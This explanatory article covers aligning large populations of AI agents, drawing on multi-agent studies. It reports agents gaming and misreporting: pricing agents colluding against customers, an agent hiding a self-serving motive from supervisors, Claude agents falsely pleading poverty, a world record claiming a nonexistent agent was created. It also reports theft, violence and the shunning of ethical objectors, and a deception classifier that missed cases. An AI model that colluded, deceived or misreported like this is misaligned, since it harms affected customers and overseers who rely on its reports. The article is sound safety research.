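# Steering large populations of autonomous AI agents toward human-compatible goals

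## What an agent population is and why aligning each agent is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a goal, so it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent population is a set of such agents that share an environment and affect one another. Companies now use groups of agents for software engineering, data analysis and customer service. One team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Developers mostly align one model at a time, training it, for example, to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. Steering a population is difficult because the group can behave badly even when every member behaves well alone.

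The model inside an agent only turns text into more text. The rest of the agent is ordinary computer code around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. In the harness that *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes, each agent has a queue of events, which are either tasks or messages from other agents. The harness takes the next event, adds it to the text that the model reads, and calls the model. If the output contains tool calls (run this program, edit that file, send this message), the harness carries them out. When the model ends its turn, the agent goes back to its queue and sits idle until a new event arrives. For each agent, the operator chooses the model, a role prompt that states the agent's responsibilities, its tools, the other agents it can reach, and its first tasks.

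Suppose a shop uses an agent to set its prices. The owner writes a role prompt instructing it to maximise profit and gives it tools to read a public listings board and post a price there. The owner can learn a good deal about this agent by testing it alone. Now suppose three competing shops each install one too. The first agent has not changed and nobody has designed a group, but the four agents now form a population because each reads the prices the others post.

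Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes almost exactly this market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had three to eight agents play a pricing game in which all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents used the public board to match one another's prices to the penny.

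### Human-compatible goals and legible communication

No agent's prompt mentions the shops' customers, even though they are the ones who pay. Human-compatible goals are outcomes that the people affected would accept, and the population has to pursue them in ways that let people understand and correct it. Both requirements are hard to write down. An instruction leaves out most of what a person wants. Anthropic gives the example "buy me new shoes", which assumes a size, a budget and a delivery time, all of which an agent may ignore if it reads the instruction literally. Fuller instructions do not solve the problem when several people are involved, because the people disagree. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 200 publications and concluded that human values contradict one another and shift with context, and that no single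 framework fits every culture and use. For instance, agents that manage city traffic may favour efficiency at the expense of fairness.

Communication is legible when a person can read the messages and the agents act on their plain meaning. Plain English makes messages readable, but it doesn't ensure that agents act on that meaning. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, and at first none knew about the others. In several runs with the model Claude Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict with a performance contest. The proposal looked neutral to the other two agents, but the agent assigned to the language Rust had noted in its private reasoning that Rust would probably win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". A supervisor who could read only the messages would have missed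 that. The price-matching sellers are an even harder case because they coordinated without sending any messages.

### A short history

Populations of artificial agents are older than language models. In the 2010s researchers studied agents that started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, usually in simple game worlds. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues put two such agents in a game where they earned a point for each apple they gathered. Each agent could also fire a beam that temporarily removed its rival after two hits, but firing earned no points. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples grew back slowly and much less where apples were plentiful. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports something similar for hide-and-seek.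 Hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes after about 25 million rounds, and after another 75 million the seekers learned to get in with ramps. As many as six strategies appeared in turn, each a response to the last, although neither side was rewarded for touching objects.

Language models brought a great deal of knowledge about human life with them, and in 2023 that made a different kind of population possible. *Generative Agents* (2023) introduced Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that all ran on the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job and acquaintances. Three mechanisms then kept its behaviour coherent:

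- The memory stream was a log, in plain English, of everything the agent perceived. The log was too long for the model to read whole, so the program gave each entry a score, recency + importance + relevance, with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and passed on the highest. Recency decayed with every game hour since the last retrieval, the model itself rated importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measured similarity to the present situation.
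- Reflection set in when the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model drew general conclusions from the last 100 entries and stored them as new memories.
- Planning produced an outline of the day in five to eight parts, which the model then split into hours and again into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent kept to its plan unless something it observed called for a reaction.

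The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 12 other agents had heard about it, and the researchers could trace each one's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. Five of the 12 came. Four of the absentees said in interviews that they were interested but had made no plan to go. Some agents walked into an occupied one-person bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her character, and over time she adopted other agents' interests. This looks like an early case of conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt the position most others hold. The researchers mainly evaluated whether behaviour in Smallville was believable, so their results provide little evidence about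 whether such a town would be safe.

Smallville is an open-ended environment, a simulated world with many possible actions and no single task that ends the run when completed. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) contrasts such worlds with joint tasks and competitive games because agents in open-ended worlds can shape their own goals and form relationships. Later simulations quickly grew in size, and *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a framework that scales to one billion agents.

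Reported population sizes can be misleading, though. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents only, opened in January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that only about 185,000 agents posted or commented in the first eight months. They also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced the registered accounts to some 17,000 people. Many controlled experiments are also far smaller than the biggest simulations. Anthropic's pricing game had at most eight agents, and its largest teams for building a computer game had 80.

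### The social dilemma

The fruit-gathering game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if everyone makes it. The standard two-agent example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
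| **A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff when both players defect, T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff to the exploited cooperator. A game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of two further conditions holds: T > R, so a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (greed), or P > S, so a player loses by cooperating with a defector (fear). The condition 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Greed and fear are both present in the table.

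Agents built on language models fail in the same way. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, the agents all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which severely reduced their total reward.

Cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group, so an operator should not simply aim for more of it. Among the sellers, holding prices high is the cooperative move and undercutting is defection. The colluding agents had solved their dilemma at the expense of customers, whose payoffs are not in the table.

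### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers evaluate honesty and refusal with a single agent and a single user. In a group, much of what an agent reads is the output of other agents, and the tests may never have included anything like it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the usual term, emergent behaviour, for system behaviour that arises through interaction and cannot be deduced from the components individually. They note that good behaviour in every component need not produce good behaviour in the whole. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes changed dramatically when the same agents, all under identical ethical instructions, spoke in a different order.

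The small tendencies of single agents can add up once the agents interact. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name, which is harmless. In another, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and they all started retrying many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

Agents' tendencies, including good ones, can also cancel out. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, set up simulated consulting firms whose agents wrote proposals by email. Some agents objected to unethical requests. The other agents ignored the objectors, then left them off later emails, and the proposal went ahead.

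An agent's tendency can also reverse in a population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which randomly paired agents score points when both choose the same word out of two. An agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight" over "gay" before any interaction, yet populations of six or more came to favour "gay". With the pair "her" and "his", agents running four different models had nearly identical leanings on their own, but populations running two of the models settled on "her" and populations running the other two settled on "his". Measuring a single agent was therefore almost useless for predicting which word its population would choose. This is a toy game, and most runs sampled from choice probabilities measured in the models instead of calling the models each time, a shortcut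 the researchers checked against direct runs.

A gap also appears in more realistic work. Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks with a tension between profit and ethics to single agents and to groups of agents, all using Claude Opus 4.1. In consulting, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that difference came from single agents refusing the task, but it was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know whether a proposal came from a single agent or a group also judged the groups' proposals less ethical. The transcripts suggest that constraints are lost when a manager agent splits up the task and no agent writes them into the sub-tasks.

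Srinivasan and colleagues then tested teams of nine, with one manager and eight programmers. Each team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it cannot do both. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients have sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and even if the other 73 go untreated at $500 each, the average is $1,445. The program's results therefore show which target its builder put first. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. For Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, the difference was about 35 points.

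Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they noticed less of the harm, and they were less likely to fix what they noticed. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility when they see it in human bystanders.

### Does good behaviour carry over after all?

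None of this proves that groups must behave worse than single agents. A model with firm enough dispositions may keep them whatever other agents send it, and some evidence supports this. When Shen and colleagues repeated their comparison using the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a group (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 on their sepsis task. On a third task, a news recommender that could win views by spreading misinformation, single agents and groups both became more cautious, but the gap between them stayed at 0.142. They also varied the structure of the consulting firms across 90 samples of 3 to 16 agents and found that it made little difference. These results count against the claim in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that the arrangement of the agents matters and the quality of the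 model does not.

OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, but this is weak evidence for the optimists' view because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini agents had trouble sending emails in the right format.

Newer models do coordinate better. In the three-way rewriting conflict, 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Anthropic also tested groups of four in which each agent held part of the evidence for a decision. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models.

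But the progress is uneven. Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out first and made peace afterwards. In the work of Srinivasan and colleagues, Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest on the news task, at 3 points. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 succeeded the model that had nearly closed the sepsis gap a few months earlier, yet they did badly on the sepsis task again in a team with a different design. The two studies share several authors and rest mainly on Claude models, so their numbers may not be typical of all agents. They do support the modest claim that good results for a single agent do not guarantee good results for a group, and that an operator has to test the population in the form in which it will run.

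Someone who runs an agent population has to decide, in roughly this order, which values and goals to set, which models to combine, whether the group will keep its position as it grows, what rules to write, and how to divide the work and settle conflicts. Once the agents are running, the operator has to supervise them and keep their messages readable. The last problem is judging how far results from a simulation carry over to real use.

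## Choosing the values and goals the agents should pursue

The operator first has to decide what the population is for and whose interests count. Suppose a clinic lets patients use agents to book appointments, and each agent's goal is to get its patient seen as early as possible. If one agent reserves four slots, keeps the best and cancels the rest, its patient benefits. But if 50 agents do the same, the calendar fills up with reservations that nobody will use, and all 50 patients wait longer. The clinic could fix this by limiting each agent to one slot and letting agents swap. That would work for the group, but the agents might still take every morning slot within seconds of its release, which would harm the wider public because patients who book by phone would get only what is left.

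Each level therefore needs its own goal and its own test. Zeng and colleagues instead divide values by source: universal principles, then the values of a country or industry, then those of an organisation, with the higher levels constraining the lower. They leave out the values of individual people, which would be a gap at the clinic, since some patients need an early appointment much more than others. They also describe two ways to arrive at values. An operator can start from written ethical principles, which outsiders can inspect, or learn values from how people behave, which avoids having to spell everything out but copies the biases in the data. If the clinic's staff have tended to give earlier slots to patients who complain, agents that learn from the records may treat complaining as a sign of need.

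### Adding up welfare

Deciding whose interests count leaves open how to weigh one person's benefit against another's. For example, the clinic might have three possible booking policies and a score for how much each policy would benefit each of three patients.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 1 | 90 |
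| **Policy B** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | **5** | 150 |
| **Policy C** | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 3 | **168** |

A utilitarian operator wants the largest sum and picks policy A. An egalitarian operator looks only at the worst-off patient and picks B. Nash welfare multiplies the scores, which favours C. The argument for the sum is that moving from A to B takes eight points from the first two patients to give the third only four. But the third patient has little reason to accept A, which counts against the sum as a human-compatible goal. The egalitarian rule also has a drawback, since it would justify any loss to the other patients for the smallest gain to the worst-off. The Nash product is a compromise, and it falls to zero if any patient gets nothing.

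One formula covers all three rules. For scores z₁ to zₙ, welfare is ((z₁^ρ + … + zₙ^ρ)/n)^(1/ρ). With ρ = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As ρ approaches 0, the ranking becomes the same as the product's, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. In the clinic example, B already beats C at ρ = −1, by 5.3 to 5.0. *GTAlign* (2025) uses the limit as ρ approaches 0 for one user and one assistant, √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L the model's. An operator should be cautious about copying this, since it lets a gain for the model make up for a loss to the person.

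These rules usually apply to a single moment. Policy A looks much less unfair if a different patient comes last each day, and *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) argues for taking past allocations into account. Tracking efficiency and fairness separately also helps. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a language model distributes resources among smaller models in 63 cases. After each round, the allocator receives its return on investment and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. Neither figure covers anyone outside the pool of recipients, such as the patients who phone.

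### Do assigned values take hold?

Developers often measure a model's values with a questionnaire, but an agent running on that model may not act on the answers. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task puts two values in conflict without mentioning the conflict. Psychologists checked the tasks and two sample solutions for each, one favouring each value, and a language model then scored what the agent did. Four of the models were given the same items first as multiple-choice questions and then as agent tasks, and their value profiles differed strikingly between the two. This comparison is better evidence than the paper's proof that agent and model values can differ, because the theorem shows little more than that the profiles match when the two settings produce the same behaviour.

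When not told which values to pursue, the 14 agents had fairly similar value profiles, with some exceptions that matter when combining models from different vendors. On a scale of everyday values, family loyalty averaged 7.54 and privacy 3.59, and every model ranked privacy last or second to last. A clinic that doesn't instruct its agents to protect privacy shouldn't assume they will.

The harness around the model also made a large difference. The researchers ran three of the models in four harnesses, and in 74% of 93 comparisons the same model's score on a value varied by more than a point across harnesses. The coding harness Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi K2.5's from 4.18 to 7.67. An operator who changes the harness therefore has to measure the agents' values again.

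The researchers then tried to impose a ranking of five moral values that was far from each agent's own. Prompts put an average of 1.3 of the five values in the right place, compared with 3.7 for skills, which are packages of instructions built into the harness. This comparison probably overstates the advantage of skills somewhat, because the researchers used the best of three harnesses for each agent when testing skills but ran the prompts in only one.

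Agent-ValueBench tests agents one at a time. *CoopValue* (Tang and Yeh) evaluates 24 models in 1,778 cooperative scenarios to see how their value preferences vary when cooperation is reciprocal, partly competitive or altruistic. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), 1,238 agents talked to one another. Each agent had the profile of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, including a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival (economic and physical security first) to self-expression. The agents discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, in about six conversations each, and another model judged which values they expressed.

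| Model | Failed to show assigned values in first two conversations (lenient) | Same, strict | Drifted later (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.5% | 55.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 62.9% | 67.9% | 6.4% |

The lenient standard, unlike the strict one, accepts a balanced position as a match. Even so, nearly half of the GPT-4o agents and more than half of the agents running on the other two models failed it at the start. The low drift is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the researchers compared the first two conversations with a full history that includes those two. The mix of values in the population also changed a good deal. Agents who were both traditional and survival-oriented made up 10.3% of the assigned profiles, but by the end their share was 18.4% with GPT-4o and between 37% and 39% with the other two models.

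Agents instructed to be persuasive had about five times the odds of failing to match their profile with GPT-4o, and about three times the odds with the other models. When age, religion, job and other personal details were removed, leaving only the values, GPT-4o's strict success rate rose from 44.2% to 71%. That test used only 82 agents, spread evenly over the possible profiles, so some of the gain may come from the different sample. Atif and colleagues treat all their percentages as approximate because judging values from conversation is subjective. Still, the results suggest that an operator should state values without a long backstory and check the first conversations instead of waiting for drift.

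### The CIVA experiment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed the values of a whole population and recorded whether it survived. Their simulated town, CIVA, starts with 25 residents, all running GPT-4o. Each has enough resources for about a week, uses roughly one unit a day, and dies on running out. A day has four steps:

1. Each resident observes its surroundings, recalls the last three days and writes a short reflection.
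2. Residents send messages to others they can see, and reply.
3. Each resident chooses to commit to a factory, explore, create a new resident or stay idle. It can also give resources away, attack someone or propose merging two factories.
4. Each factory divides its output equally among its workers. Residents then use up their daily ration and summarise the day for their memory.

A factory with n workers runs at 1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))) of its capacity, which is half with six workers and 86% with 12. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25 units, so they can never quite feed 25 residents. If the factories were equal in size and the residents were split evenly among them, total output would be only about 17 units. Stronger residents can escape the shortage by attacking others, since an attack is more likely to succeed the richer the attacker is compared with the victim. A successful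 attacker kills the victim and takes its resources.

The researchers used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They tested each value with one prompt that endorsed it and one that rejected it, giving every resident the same prompt. They ran each condition three times and compared the average population, divided by the starting population, with that of a town without assigned values.

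The town collapsed quickly when residents rejected benevolence or security, and it stayed stable when they endorsed either one. Endorsing power or stimulation kept the population low throughout. Whether residents endorsed or rejected conformity made almost no difference. Surprisingly, the town grew more when residents rejected tradition. Judging by the logs, they then seemed to accept newcomers and new arrangements more readily.

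To measure how large a loss the town could absorb, the researchers estimated the average daily change in population at each population size. The change is zero at two sizes. The town tends to return to the higher one, but if it falls below the lower one, it usually keeps shrinking. The gap between the two sizes, which is the loss the town can absorb, was 19.0 residents in the town without assigned values. It narrowed to 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence and widened to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. Rejecting power also narrowed it, to 11.2. In the logs, residents who rejected power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. An operator who removes power as a bad value could therefore leave the population less able to recover from losses.

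GPT-5 then searched the logs for harmful and cooperative behaviour. A manual check of 30 of its annotated excerpts found no errors. Endorsing power correlated with more betrayal and deception (both 0.87), while endorsing benevolence correlated with more sycophancy (0.79). In one run without benevolence, a resident gave another a gift to strengthen their alliance. Later it thanked its ally for helping, suggested a factory merger and attacked the same day with the message "Sorry, it's just business."

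An operator might care about more than population size. Endorsing tradition made the town smaller but raised a fairness index (one minus the Gini coefficient) from 0.5 to 0.7. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off might prefer that town, although the index covers only residents who are still alive. Any single measure can miss a tradeoff like this, including the Stability Score that researchers use to compare written rules.

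I wouldn't read the results as a ranking of values for real systems. The shortage of food makes cooperation unusually important. The prompts are also blunt. The one that rejects benevolence tells residents to act by "focusing on your own advantage and disregarding their well-being", so some of the betrayal comes from agents following instructions. The researchers did find similar patterns with a Mistral model, and benevolence had the same effect in a town of 100 residents, but they tested no other value at that size. My main reservation, which would apply even to a perfect replication, is that no people live in CIVA, so a thriving town shows only that its values suit the agents.

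### The same values for everyone, or a mixture

Some of the CIVA results favour giving everyone the same values. In a smaller town of 15 residents, Zhang and colleagues varied the share who held a given value from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. When all residents endorsed benevolence, the population measure was nearly twice as high as when 75% did. When the value was power, outcomes worsened sharply at a share between 50% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues mention both figures, and they tested too few shares, with only three runs each, to show which is right.

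Mixing values seems to help more with discussion. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents running Llama 3.1. Some groups shared one broad value orientation, some had a balanced mix, and some had no assigned values. The agents chatted freely for 25 rounds, then each proposed two rules for their community. Balanced groups scored highest on a combined measure of conversation depth, rule quality and resilience, and groups without assigned values scored lowest. According to the abstract, extreme diversity causes instability, but the reported results improve steadily up to the fully balanced groups, so it is unclear how much diversity is too much. Rich discussion also doesn't mean that agents will behave safely when resources are scarce.

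A mixture can be hard to create. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the cultural identities of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand and asked them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured diversity as the average distance between two agents' answers, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. The majority answers of real people in the five countries score 44.07. When all five agents ran on the same model, the scores for 18 models ranged from 20.44 to 36.12, and combining models raised the best score by only 1.65 points. How well each agent matched its own country was almost uncorrelated with the diversity of the group (−0.12), so an operator who checks the agents one by one could easily miss how similar their answers are.

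Diversity fell by another 1.27 points on average once the agents saw one another's answers, and four more rounds didn't restore it. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) helps explain why some differences fade and others last. It fits the line y = βx + c, where x is how strongly the messages an agent reads endorse a value and y is how strongly the agent then endorses it. A β of 0.6 means a one-point shift in the messages moves the agent by 0.6 points. Averaged over 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, and it varied even more between values.

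The researchers then arranged agents in several layers of five, with each layer reading the previous layer's answers, and disturbed the first layer. They did this for three values, with a β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If every layer passed on exactly a share β of the disturbance, 94%, 21% and 2% of it would remain after three more layers. The simulations broadly matched this pattern, with the disturbance persisting for the first value and dying out quickly for the last. A high β makes it harder to keep agents different and lets one compromised agent shift the others in the same direction.

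It is probably best to give every agent the same few values about how to treat others, and to vary what they pay attention to and which interests they represent. At the clinic, all agents would refuse to deceive one another or hoard slots, but some would represent patients who phone or need urgent care. None of these experiments tested that combination, so an operator would have to try it on a small population first.

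A group with too little diversity tends to concentrate on a few options. Xu and colleagues had two groups of five agents vote on 13 public projects, and the less diverse group gave most of its support to a few. The groups represented different countries, so diversity may not be the only cause. Broken alliances, attacks and deceptive messages are signs that agents share too few values about how to treat one another. In CIVA, the population also recovered more slowly from small losses when half the residents rejected benevolence. An operator can watch for slower recovery before a collapse, but detecting it would take a long record because the difference was slight (the correlation between one day's deviation from the average population and the next day's rose from 0.985 to 0.993).

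## Choosing which models share a world

After setting the goals, the operator has to choose which models will run the agents. A population that runs on one model is easier to test, but identical agents tend to make identical mistakes. Mixing models may avoid some of these mistakes, and the operator often has little choice but to mix them. At the clinic, for example, patients might bring their own agents from several companies. But a model that behaves well among copies of itself may behave differently among other models.

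*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five simulated worlds of ten agents each. Four worlds each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Each run was to last 15 days without interruption, far longer than most experiments with agents.

### How the worlds worked

The researchers, from the New York company Emergence AI, gave every world the same ten characters, starting resources and rules, and a map of more than 40 places with live real-world weather and news. Agents had over 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, searching the internet, trading and voting. Many tools worked only in one place, so an agent had to walk to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research. Each agent also had an event log, a diary and a record of its relationships, all of which lasted for the whole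 run.

Agents lost energy constantly and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also ask another agent for credits or steal them.

The agents could change the rules of their world by voting. A proposal passed when 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so in a full world of ten a proposal needed six more votes. An administrator, a separate language model that the agents couldn't see, then carried out the decision. It could amend the constitution, add a tool, create an agent or remove one. Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World* describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

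All the worlds had the same rules. Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as prohibited. The prompts, tool descriptions and starting constitution that they published call the first three illegal or criminal, but don't explicitly ban lying or hoarding. The researchers also deliberately gave agents reasons to misbehave, to create moral dilemmas. One passage in the prompts tells agents that they can restore their influence if they "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as the first example, and then adds that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's were to take what it could and trade in secrets. The crime counts therefore describe how agents behave under these conditions, and they would probably be much lower in an ordinary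 office system.

### Survival, crime and votes

The researchers scored each world on eleven indicators because they expected any single one to be misleading. The three indicators of survival and safety are how many agents were alive at the end, how many punches, thefts and arsons succeeded, and how often agents did something dishonest that no dedicated tool recorded, mostly deception. The three for self-government are the share of votes in favour of proposals, the number of articles added to the constitution, and the number of new tools the agents built. The three for activity are the share of buildings that at least three agents visited, the share of tools that at least three agents used, and the amount of public writing. The last two measure ties between agents. One covers the number and variety of relationships they declared, and the other covers how equally they shared credits and how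 often credits changed hands.

The table gives the main results. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's blog post and the other columns from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| **Gemini** | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| **Grok** | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
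| **Mixed** | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok world collapsed fastest. On the first day the intelligence specialist, Blackbox, punched the conflict mediator, Anchor, who hit back at once. About an hour later the resource strategist, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Retaliation like this continued until all ten agents were dead, after about four days. In the Gemini world every agent survived, but crime was still rising when the run ended.

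The ten agents in the GPT-5-mini world committed only two crimes, almost as few as the agents in the Claude world. But they neglected to do what they needed to stay alive, and all of them died within a week without casting a vote.

The Claude world was the most stable. Within a day its agents had passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. The researchers consider 55–85% healthy, and Emergence AI calls the Claude world's voting a "rubber-stamp dynamic". This worry is fair, but the voting rule may have inflated the figure. A proposal passed automatically on its sixth vote, and proposals averaged 5.7 votes, so agents who would have objected may have arrived too late to vote.

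The mixed world led on nearly all the measures of activity. Its agents visited every building, used 82% of the standard tools, wrote 360 public posts and transferred more credits per agent than those in any other surviving world. Seven of them also died, but an operator who monitored only activity would have judged this world the healthiest of the five.

Official records could also be misleading. After the deaths in the mixed world, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, and the agents set up a welcome procedure and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never existed. Both a population's account of what it has done and what its agents tell one another need checking against the actual state of the system.

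### Deception in the world without crime

In the 18 verified cases from the Claude world, agents pretended to be poor. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one. The credit ledger, which recorded every transfer, theft and reward, showed that the agent still had credits.

To find such cases, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions logged in the five worlds, including speech, private diary entries and to-do lists. It read them in batches of 50 and flagged 81 as deception. The researchers then checked claims about credits against the ledger, and other claims against the logs of votes, proposals and other actions. They confirmed 39 of the flags. Another 14 were false alarms, and 17 concerned claims that no record could settle, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. The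 last 11 came from two experiments in the Claude world in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would respond. The researchers left those out of the count because it is debatable whether a declared experiment is a violation.

The classifier raised false alarms mainly by mistaking true accusations for invented ones and open offers to buy votes for lies. For example, one Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson. The logs confirmed both, but the classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication. The first kind of error is particularly harmful because an operator who automatically punished flagged agents would punish those that report misconduct.

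Corrupt offers were also much more common than corrupt deals. Agents in the Grok world offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five worlds, the researchers could confirm only two vote trades and no bribes. In one of those trades, the recipient returned the money.

The count of 18 does not show that Claude agents are unusually dishonest. The researchers counted each message separately, so one false plea sent to five agents counted as five deceptions, and the Claude world's 29 flags came from about six episodes. Its ten agents also stayed alive for the whole run, which gave them more time to lie. The Grok world had four verified cases in about four days, so both worlds had roughly one a day. The method also missed some deception, because the classifier saw only the first 300 characters of an action's details, and when a batch failed to process, the software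 recorded all 50 actions as innocent. The classifier belonged to the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world, which may have lowered the count there.

Agents in a population that never breaks a hard rule can still regularly deceive each other. Neither crime statistics nor an unaudited classifier would have revealed this deception.

### The mixed world and normative drift

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. The next table shows the percentage of agents' actions that broke the rules in that world and in the world where every agent ran on the same model.

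| Model | Violations among copies of itself | Violations in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| **Grok** | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| **Claude** | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues attribute these changes to normative drift, in which the behaviour of surrounding agents changes how well an agent keeps rules. They think the calmer agents restrained the Grok agents, and the violent ones slightly corrupted the Claude agents. In an interview for Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil added that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. However, the paper does not measure this spread.

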